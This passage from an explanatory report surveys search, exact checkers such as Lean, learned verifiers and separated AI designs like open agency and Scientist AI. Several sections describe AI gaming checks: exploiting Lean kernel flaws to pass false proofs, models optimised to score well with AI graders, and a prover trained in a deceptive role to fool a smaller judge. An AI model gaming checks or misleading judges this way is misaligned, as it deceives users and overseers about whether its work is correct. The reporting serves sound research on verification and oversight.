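The best-known measure of what tree search adds comes from Go. In 2017, DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, with and without search. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the same network with tree search reached 5,185. By the usual formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Search helped this much even though the network had already been trained to imitate the results of its own searches. But the search also ran the network many times for each move, so this comparison can't separate the effect of searching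 from the effect of extra computation. The same is true of Leela's search, which corrected nearly all of the forgotten puzzles.

### When does it help to check partial answers?

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, calculated how many times a program has to query a language model with and without checks along the way. In their simplest example, the model writes $D$ random binary digits, and the only acceptable answer is all zeros. If the program can check only finished answers, it needs $2^D D$ queries on average. If it can check after every digit, it can redo a wrong digit immediately, and it needs $2D$ queries on average. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million queries compared with 40.

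The checker in this example has to meet a demanding condition. Given a partial answer $s$, it must accept exactly when some continuation would make the whole answer acceptable:

$$V(s) = 1 \iff \text{there is an } s' \text{ such that } s \text{ followed by } s' \text{ is acceptable}$$

Botta and colleagues prove that a program without such a checker can face an intractable task even when the rule for acceptable answers is trivial. They construct a model that leads to an acceptable answer after only one of the $2^{D-1}$ possible openings, with nothing to indicate which one. Any program needs at least $2^{D-1}$ queries on average in the worst case.

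For hard problems, though, the checker may have to do the difficult part. Checking a finished factorisation of 8,051 only requires multiplying 83 by 97, but checking whether "8" is a good first digit requires finding out whether any factor starts with 8. Botta and colleagues' other hardness proof uses the problem of choosing weights that add up to an exact total. Adding up a finished choice is easy, but a checker that could always judge an unfinished one quickly would make the whole problem quick to solve. Under standard assumptions about hard problems, that isn't possible in every case. A checker can therefore sharply reduce the number of queries to the model without a similar drop in the total work. Partial checks save work when they take little computation, as with matching brackets or detecting illegal moves.

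In practice, most checkers of partial text are learned models that make mistakes. The language model can also reach a point where every good next token is very improbable, so redoing one token at a time takes too long. Botta and colleagues therefore let the program backtrack when the checker rejects the text. It deletes the last few tokens, replaces them with the ones the language model rates most probable, and continues. They chose the most probable tokens because unusual text tends to lead the model into further errors, much like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed. When a language model wrote test cases for Python functions, this method gave more accurate and more varied results with less computation than the usual sampling methods.

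Checking more often isn't always better. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the combined computation of a model and a learned checker. With a strong mathematics model, checking after every third step gave about 88% accuracy on a standard test. This was slightly more accurate than checking after every step and took about a quarter of the computation. A weaker model did best on the same test with a check after every step.

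### Planning with external checkers

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose LLM-Modulo, a planning method that puts a language model in a loop with exact checkers. The model suggests a plan, the checkers test it against the rules of the task, and if it fails, the model uses their criticism to write another. Any plan the loop returns is correct because the checkers have approved it, but the loop finds a plan only if the model eventually suggests a correct one.

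They argue that a language model can't be doing principled reasoning, because it spends the same time on every token however hard the question is. They think that models retrieve approximate plans from memory instead. They also reject the common view that a model should find checking a plan easier than making one, since the amount of reasoning a task requires makes no difference to a model that is only retrieving.

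Tests of the models of the time supported this view. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks into a given arrangement, GPT-4 solved 34% of the problems, but only 4% when the experimenters gave the actions and objects misleading names. When the task was to colour a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour, it was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Asking it to criticise its own colourings made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct ones and replaced them.

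External checkers helped. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, in a loop with exact checkers on five sets of hard problems, and success on the harder graph colourings rose to as much as 94%. In some domains, a smaller and cheaper model in the same kind of loop did as well or better.

The claim that language models can't plan by themselves no longer holds for more recent models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Their Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the earlier tests. The models had no tools, and a checker scored their plans only after they had finished. The table compares two of the models with Scorpion Maidu, a conventional search program that had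 won one of the competition's tracks.

| Tasks | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (45) | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Making and serving sandwiches (45) | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Sokoban (45) | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Planetary rovers (45) | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| All eight domains (360) | 234 | 205 | 245 |
| All eight, with every name scrambled (360) | 234 | 152 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 improved so much because it was trained to reason. After that training, one network still proposes steps, judges them and writes the plan, so coupling can't explain the earlier models' poor results. Familiarity with the domains may explain some of the success, since Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of them even with scrambled names. But on the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks when the names were scrambled.

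Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and without a checker, a user could not be sure that any particular plan worked. Where someone has already written out the exact rules, a separate search program also uses computation far more efficiently. Scorpion Maidu runs on one processor core and often finishes within seconds, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips. The language models' main advantage is that they can also work from an ordinary description, with no formal rules.

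### Proofs that a program can check

Formal mathematics provides the strongest evidence for exact checking. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks every step. For example, to prove that 8,051 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, a model can supply 83 and 97 and have Lean confirm that they meet the conditions. If it supplies 81 instead of 83, Lean reports an error and the model can try again.

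For a longer proof, the model breaks the theorem into smaller statements and proves them separately. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where many AI agents can do this together. No one can change a statement once it is published. The platform accepts a proof only if it proves exactly that statement, adds no new assumptions and contains no "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof. An agent can also submit a disproof, or reduce a statement to several easier ones for others to prove.

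By 2025, DeepSeek's specialised models had proved 88.9% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of competition-style maths problems in formal language. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and wrote out its results in full in Lean.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days in August 2026. The proof followed a known argument, but its size makes it an extreme test of reliability. Applying LeCun's formula to lines instead of tokens, a 90% chance of getting all 13 million right would require an error rate of about one line in 120 million. The agents made far more errors than that, but Lean caught the ones in their proofs, and the agents could fix them. In terms of Miranda's model,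 the checker made nearly every error recoverable.

The agents couldn't use Lean to decide which statements were worth trying to prove, so they reviewed one another's work, and their reviews were fallible. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* recounts that on the last day one agent approved a false lemma, and another then found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. A false lemma that passed review would have wasted time, but it couldn't have made the final proof wrong, because an agent would still have needed to write a proof of the lemma that Lean accepted.

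The project needed more than a checker, though. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the project to Prove2Me, which keeps a shared graph of what has been proved and what remains. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

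### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but the statement may not say what its author meant. If the statement about 8,051 leaves out "greater than 1", a model can prove it with 1 × 8,051. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus, the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum. The first formula below says this, and the second differs only in word order:

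$$\exists x\;\forall y:\ f(y) \le f(x) \qquad\qquad \forall y\;\exists x:\ f(y) \le f(x)$$

The second means that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true because the two points can be the same. Lean will accept a proof of either version.

Such mistakes seem to be common when models translate ordinary problems into Lean. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) estimates that only about 43% of the machine-translated statements that Lean proved were faithful to the original problem. This rough estimate comes from one person's reading of 45 examples. In one case, the answer to a problem was 129, and the formal statement said only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. *ProofVMM* (2026) cites a proof that no automatic check can decide in every case whether a translation has kept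 the original meaning.

On Prove2Me, a person has to approve the main theorem, the definitions it uses and the key steps, but not the thousands of smaller statements in between. To help, an agent that hasn't seen the original statement translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the two. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was easy to check because it is one line long and Lean's main mathematical library already contained a version of it. A separate program confirmed that Anthropic's proof established the intended statement.

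The checker itself can also be faulty. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof had no gaps that Lean could detect but exploited a flaw in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains that the flaw allowed a malicious program to prove anything. The developers fixed it within an hour of receiving a report. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this flaw, though Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both Lean's flaw and a different one in nanoda.

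Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another false proof, which relied on a mismatch between two ways of running the same Lean code. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one that should have made a reader suspicious. Anthropic's build fails if its proof uses any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, and nanoda also accepted that whole proof. Exploiting flaws like these takes deliberate effort, so they are a greater concern when a model is searching for any way to pass the check than when it makes an honest mistake.

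Most questions people ask a chatbot have no formal statement that Lean can check. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had models write small Python programs that test for signs of a correct answer, then improved the programs using examples of right and wrong answers. Letting a model use these programs as tools raised its accuracy by up to 17 percentage points. The programs are deterministic and readable, but an answer can pass every test and still be wrong.

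### Is it the separation or the extra computation?

Nearly all of these gains came with extra computation. Showing that separation itself helps would require a system with separate parts to beat a single chain of thought that uses the same amount of computation.

Whether it is better to use a fixed token budget on many short tries or one long chain depends on the problem. With a budget of 10,000 tokens and an exact checker, ten independent tries of 1,000 tokens, each with a 20% chance of success, give a correct answer 89% of the time. One long chain would have to succeed more often than that to be the better choice. If each short try succeeds only 2% of the time, the ten together reach 18%, which a long chain could easily beat. And if the problem needs more than 1,000 tokens of working in sequence, as a long series of repeated squarings might, all ten tries will fail.

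Published comparisons give mixed results. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about whether refining one answer beats sampling many when both use equal computation. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) made a reasoning model skip its written reasoning, sampled several answers in parallel and selected one, using a checker where the task had one. This matched the accuracy of a full chain of thought in about a seventh of the time, though parallel sampling saves time even when it uses more total computation. On two sets of mathematics problems with tight token limits, skipping the reasoning also helped without parallel sampling, so separate selection can't explain all of the benefit.

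Kang and colleagues' Sokoban experiment came closer to isolating the effect of moving search outside the model. Once a program blocked illegal moves, a model that wrote out its own search did almost as well as an outside search program, so most of the benefit seems to have come from enforcing the rules exactly.

Further training might also reduce the benefit of an outside search. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests that models may gain from search partly because they are undertrained. GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 in planning fits this idea, although AlphaGo Zero still gained from search after extensive training on the results of its own searches.

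Extra computation probably explains most of what search adds, and a single network can do much of that computation in its chain of thought. An exact checker adds a test that doesn't depend on what the model has learned. If a model misjudges an invalid step as valid, it may repeat the mistake however long it reasons, but Lean will reject the step every time. In the Fermat project, Lean accepted or rejected each proof and Prove2Me tracked what remained, but Claude still chose what to try, wrote the proofs and revised them.

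## What happens when the checker is itself a learned model?

No exact checker can judge a legal argument, a medical explanation or a research plan. For these, developers can use a learned verifier, a model that judges answers using what it learned in training. It may be a separate model or the one that wrote the answer, run again in a new query. Unlike Lean, a learned verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, which limits how much extra tries can help.

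### How models learn to judge

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an influential early learned checker. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, a program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and a second model learned to predict the mark. For a new problem, the second model scored a new batch of solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score. With this kind of checker, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 175 billion that answered once.

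A verifier trained only on final answers may give a high score to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had people label about 800,000 steps and trained a verifier to estimate the probability that each step was correct. They multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. On harder competition problems, with 1,860 solutions to choose from, this verifier picked one with the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a verifier trained on final answers.

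Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to rate an answer or choose between two. This works for almost any subject, but it is hard to know what standard the judge applies. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, narrowed the task. Their system searches for facts that a good answer should contain, then a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on a larger model's judgements, checks the answer for each fact. This small model did about as well as a judge with more than 200 billion parameters.

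### How many accepted answers are right?

Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)\,b}$$

The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers when the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| Right answers before judging | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
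|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The same judge's approval is much less reliable on questions the model usually gets wrong, where people most need a judge. Sampling until the judge accepts an answer takes about four tries on average when 20% of answers are right and about nine when 2% are, but the accepted answer is equally likely to be right however many tries it took. For 90% of accepted answers to be right in the last row, the judge could accept only about 1 in 490 wrong answers.

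Over a mixed set of questions, more tries can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right. If half the questions are like those in the second row and half like those in the third, 53% of the answers accepted on the first try are right. If the model keeps trying until every question has an accepted answer, the share falls to 42%, because most of the additional accepted answers are to hard questions.

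*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect in programming, with unit tests as the checkers. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They aren't learned models, but they also accept some wrong answers, so the same arithmetic applies. Models wrote at least 200 solutions to each short Python task. The study accepted the solutions that passed the standard tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which of these were right.

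Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. For some of these models, accepted solutions were right less often than GPT-4o's single tries, so no number of tries would have let them catch up. Much of the effect came from tasks with especially poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also scored each right solution as 1 and subtracted between 0 and 8 for each wrong one that passed. When wrong solutions carried a penalty, the best number of tries was often five or fewer, even with nothing subtracted for the tries themselves, and for some weak models it was zero. Similarly, if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a user gains from the judge's choices in the second row of the table, but in the third row would be better off with no answer.

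### Can a model judge 200 of its own answers?

A judge that gives graded scores can do better than one that only accepts or rejects. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, write 200 answers to each question. The same model then judged repeatedly, in new queries, whether each answer was correct, and the system averaged the verdicts into a score. When several answers had nearly equal scores, the model compared them in pairs. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly in a single run.

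| Method | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Most common of 200 answers | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Most common of 1,000 answers | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Best of 200 by the model's own judgement | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one answer | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

On one problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, 124 of the 200 answers were "1" and only one was the correct "601". The model gave the correct answer an average score of 98%, compared with 36% for the most common answer and 76% for the best-scoring wrong one. A judge that accepted 10% of wrong answers would have accepted about 20 of the 199 wrong answers here.

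The same network generated and judged the answers, so evaluating them separately didn't require a separate model. Taking the most common answer gave nearly the same result with 1,000 answers as with 200, so the judging added something that more answers alone did not. But the judging also used a lot of computation. In tests of how performance scales, Zhao and colleagues collected 50 verdicts on each of the 200 answers, or 10,000 per question.

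In published results, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview came close to Gemini's scores on three of the four tests with one answer per question. When Zhao and colleagues ran it themselves, it did worse on AIME but scored 77% on LiveBench Reasoning, above the 69% Gemini reached by judging its own answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that separate judging beats a single chain of thought given the same amount of computation.

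Zhao and colleagues also found that models were surprisingly poor judges without help. The judge was more accurate when it saw several answers side by side, since mistakes are likely where the answers disagree. It also helped to have the judge first rewrite an answer as a formal proof with separate lemmas.

### Do more candidates help or mislead the judge?

Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions with at least one right candidate, the judge chose correctly more often as the number of candidates grew, even though it had more wrong answers to reject. They think this is because a larger pool is more likely to include a right answer with clear, complete reasoning, which is easier to recognise.

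Cobbe and colleagues found that their verifier's choices improved as the number of solutions per problem rose to about 400, then got worse. They suggested that with so many solutions to choose from, the system was finding wrong ones that the verifier scored highly.

Even a very good judge can have this problem. Imagine a model that is right 20% of the time and a judge that scores every right answer above every ordinary wrong one. But one answer in 1,000 is wrong in a way that happens to get a still higher score. If the system always returns the top scorer out of $N$ answers, it is right with probability

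$$0.999^N - 0.799^N$$

The first term is the chance that none of the answers fools the judge, and the second removes the cases where all of them are ordinary wrong answers.

| Candidates | Chance that the top scorer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 25 | 97% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

This judge would have a nearly perfect AUROC of about 0.999, but that average is a poor guide to the few answers at the very top of a large pool. One remedy is to stop at a moderate number of candidates, but finding the best number requires a set of questions with known answers. Another is to pass the top few candidates to a different judge, which is unlikely to have exactly the same weaknesses.

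Training a model on a judge's scores can make the problem worse. Sampling finds a misleading answer only by luck, but reinforcement learning makes such answers more common each time they earn a reward. Ma and colleagues check for specific facts instead of comparing answers in pairs, partly because they consider pairwise judges especially vulnerable. In November 2026, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", even where that differs from what the user wanted. He gives this as an impression rather than a measurement, and it doesn't establish that a learned judge in training was the cause.

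### Several judges with the same blind spots

Requiring several judges to accept an answer should reduce false acceptances. If three judges each accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, all three will accept 73% of right answers and 0.1% of wrong ones. When only 2% of the candidates are right, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 16% with one judge to 94% with all three.

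Now suppose that half of the wrong answers each judge accepts fool all three. All three judges then accept about 5% of wrong answers, and only 23% of the answers they all accept are right. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. Asking one judge the same question 50 times would hardly help either, because that averages out its random mistakes but leaves any consistent ones.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

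A judge can also share the generator's blind spots. For example, Davidson and colleagues' retrained models still accepted outdated facts. A judge with access to a current source would help more here than another model with the same knowledge. Ma and colleagues' fact lists are one way to provide that access, as long as the search finds the right pages.

Combining judges can still work well when their errors differ enough. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes a method that weights each judge by its estimated accuracy, inferred largely from how often the judges agree with one another. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers, and none of the judges was larger. The combined judges picked a correct answer about 88% of the time on average, roughly matching OpenAI's o3-mini. The method needs few labelled examples, but it can overestimate the judges' accuracy if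 most of them share a mistake.

### Using a learned judge to decide what to check

A learned judge is much safer when it is used only to choose which answers to check. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studied systems in which a lightweight learned model scores every answer and a resource-intensive exact check determines which answers are accepted. The learned model's mistakes can then waste checks or lengthen the search, but they can't cause the system to return a wrong answer.

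Let $c_g$ be the cost of writing and scoring an answer, $c_v$ the cost of checking one, and $h(r)$ the chance that an answer with score $r$ is right. If all of this is known, the cheapest policy is to check an answer only when $h(r)$ is above a threshold $\tau$, which satisfies

$$c_v\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h(r) - \tau,\, 0)\big] = \tau\,c_g$$

The average cost of finding a right answer is then $c_v/\tau$.

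For example, suppose writing and scoring an answer takes 1 unit of work and checking it takes 20. One answer in ten gets a high score, and half of these are right, compared with 2% of the rest. The threshold is 1/3, so the system should check only the high-scoring answers and discard the others. Finding a right answer then takes 60 units on average, compared with about 309 if the system checks everything.

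In practice, nobody knows $h$ in advance, and it varies from question to question. Dughmi and colleagues' method starts with a few answers and checks those with the highest scores. If none passes, it writes more answers and checks more of them. They tested it on competition mathematics and programming problems for which at least one sampled answer was correct. The method solved every problem, and the cheapest fixed plan that did the same cost 2.9 times as much on mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming.

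The guarantee that resource use stays within a constant factor of the optimum requires higher-scoring answers to be at least as likely to be right as lower-scoring ones. Wrong answers that the judge scores highly can break this condition at the top of the range. The exact check would still reject them, but each rejection would take a full check.

### Judging research proposals

A learned judge is hardest to build where people often disagree about what is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on choosing between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and rated one at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers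 would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the others ranged from about 41% to just above chance. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. By the earlier arithmetic, a judge that accepted 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones would raise the share of good proposals from 20% to only 27%.

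Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging research proposals, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions warned against this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions but, judging by its overall score, on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A system that used such a judge to pick the best of many proposals for one question would tend to select those that restated the question most faithfully.

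Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. None of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested this way improved consistently.

The comparison with people is less clear-cut than 60% against 77% suggests. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, and even afterwards they did better than chance only when they felt strongly confident. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a co-author accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. A commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The labels also record which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the research to see which would have worked.

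Models do much better when experiments test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems with measurable scores. The model being tested chose each experiment, a second AI agent wrote the code and reported the result, and the model then chose the next one. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, matched the human experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing power (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37). In these tasks a bad idea soon produces a bad result, so the model doesn't have to rely on its own opinion of the idea. The two tests also used different models and required different skills, so feedback may explain only part of the difference in performance.

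## Is a system of separate parts easier to understand?

When one component generates candidate answers and another scores them, the program has to pass candidates and scores between the two, and it can save both. People can later see which candidates were rejected, run the scorer on them again, or replace the scorer to see whether the choice changes. A network that answers directly leaves no such record, because its intermediate results are long lists of numbers, none labeled as candidates or scores.

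In Leela's mistake with the rook sacrifice, the policy output favoured a losing move, while the value output correctly rated the positions that followed. A record of those scores is enough to trace the mistake to the policy, but Sandmann and colleagues had to experiment on the network's activations to explain it.

A reader might want to check that an answer is right, see which alternatives the system considered, or understand why it chose one. A system of separate parts could help with one of these well and another badly.

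### Drexler's open agency

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues against handing large projects to a single agent that makes its own plans and carries them out. In an open agency, several generative models write competing plans, a variety of critics help select one, and other agents carry it out in small steps, with budgets and schedules. People supply the goals and can revise the plan as the work proceeds. Drexler is concerned with tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, and accepts that a single agent may be fine for driving a car.

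In this arrangement, one component writes a plan and another acts on it, so the plan can't exist only as activations inside the network that wrote it. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection, but acknowledges that people may not always understand a plan that another component can follow. If developers trained the planner and the agents together, the two might even develop a shorthand that means little to anyone else.

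An open agency is a way of arranging components, and large models could fill any or all of the roles. People already use AI in roughly this way when they ask it for several options and let it act only on the one they choose. Anthropic's Fermat project, which uses many agents, Lean and Prove2Me, is a more ambitious example. The extra components use more computation. One commenter on Drexler's essay guessed that such a system would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware to run.

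### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system called Scientist AI, in which one component generates theories about the world and another uses them to answer questions. Neither component is meant to have goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divide the work further. The table compares their design with Drexler's.

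| Job | Open agency | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Generative models write plans | An Explainer suggests statements that bear on the question |
| Judging | Critics compare the plans | A Predictor estimates how probable each statement and the answer are |
| Acting | Agents carry out limited tasks | Ordinary code, called the Scaffold, uses the Predictor's estimates |
| Preventing harm | Independent monitors help people revise the plan | A Guardrail withholds outputs that the Predictor rates as too risky |

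Suppose someone asks whether a drug works, and a trial has reported that it does. The Explainer might suggest the statement "the trial was properly randomised". The Predictor gives this a probability of 70%. It then estimates an 80% chance that the drug works if the statement is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The answer is the weighted average:

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.65$$

If the trial wasn't randomised, the probability that the drug works falls to 30%. A reader can see from this that the answer depends heavily on the trial's design, and can look up that design.

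The Predictor can also answer directly, in one forward pass, and training is supposed to make that answer agree with the 65%. Ordinary language models often lack even simpler kinds of consistency. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that the probabilities they assign to a statement and its opposite may not add up to 1.

But an explanation can agree with the answer and still be wrong. The Predictor would also reach 65% if it gave the statement a probability of 50% and the drug a 90% chance of working if the statement is true and 40% if it is false. Training should rule out many of the wrong combinations, because the same probabilities have to fit many other questions, but a consistent set of probabilities can still be wrong.

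The Guardrail compares two predictions, the probability of harm if the system releases an output, $p_1$, and the probability if it withholds it, $p_0$. It withholds the output when

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 1$, it would withhold an output that raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, because the difference is about 1.1. People can inspect both predictions and change the threshold without retraining anything, but they can't tell from the predictions why the Predictor arrived at 0.3%.

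LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, describes it as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator". The parts are less separate than this suggests, because the same Predictor judges the Explainer's statements, gives the answer and estimates the harm for the Guardrail. If the Predictor fails to recognise some danger, it may do all three jobs badly. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding other controls that are at least partly independent of the Predictor.

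Scientist AI is still mostly a design. It calls for rewriting most text, before training, as a record of who claimed what, so that "someone wrote that the drug works" counts as a fact and "the drug works" remains a question. Bengio and colleagues (2026) set requirements for this step but give no finished algorithm, and they leave the main experiments to future work. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and had not settled on an eventual product. Its immediate aim was a guardrail for existing models. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, nobody outside LawZero can test whether Scientist AI's explanations are easier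 to follow than a language model's.

### Can a reader check the answer?

Checking an answer doesn't require understanding how a system found it. Reading the 13 million lines of Lean in the Fermat project would take 150 days at one line a second without a break, but Lean can check the proof without anyone reading it. The check works the same way whether one network or a hundred components wrote the proof. Readers can be confident in the proof because the checker is separate from the system that wrote it, and dividing that system into parts wouldn't add to their confidence.

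Without an exact checker, a reader depends on the answer setting out its reasoning clearly, and developers can train models to do this better. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could judge. In each round, the small model first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The strong model then practised a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for right solutions that the small model accepted, and a deceptive role, in which it was rewarded for wrong ones that the small model accepted. The deceptive solutions gave the small model harder examples to learn from in the next round.

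As training went on, human judges with little time also became more accurate at assessing solutions from the helpful role. When a model was trained only to get the right answer, the judges became less accurate, making nearly twice as many mistakes on its solutions as on those of a less heavily optimised model.

But the model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained only to be right. The method also taught the strong model to mislead people. The judges became less accurate at assessing the solutions it wrote in its deceptive role.

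After training, the helpful model writes its solution as a single text, with no separate component to judge it. A combined system can therefore be easy to check. Using one model to find the answer and another to rewrite the solution so that people can check it might still help recover the lost accuracy. The rewritten solution might have little to do with how the first model reached its answer, but that wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to know whether the answer was right.

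### Which alternatives did the system consider?

AlphaZero's search can record, for each move, the probability that the policy gave it, how often the search visited it, and the average value of the positions it led to. A few lines of ordinary code then choose a move from the visit counts, so the record contains the basis for the choice. A language model's chain of thought may not contain the basis for its answer, since models often don't mention hints that changed their answers.

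At 80,000 positions a second, one minute of search covers 4.8 million positions, so people have to rely on summaries instead of reading the whole record. The record also leaves out any candidate that the generator never proposed, and doesn't show why the generator didn't propose it.

This omission matters most for open questions, where the generator determines much of the answer. Suppose critics choose one of ten plans, each 500 tokens long. Picking one plan out of ten settles $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. If the generator settled just one bit with each token, it had settled 500 bits before the critics saw the plan. The comparison is rough, because a few bits can make the difference between a good plan and a disastrous one. But a record of the critics' scores would reveal very little about how the generator produced the plans.

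Combined systems can also reveal alternatives. When a language model answers directly, its next-token probabilities show which first tokens it might have written. For the factors of 8,051, these tokens might include 83 and 81, but the probabilities don't show whether the model compared any complete answers. A model that reasons in writing may name several candidates and give reasons for rejecting them. In Kang and colleagues' LinTree format, the model also numbers its branches, so a program can rebuild the whole search.

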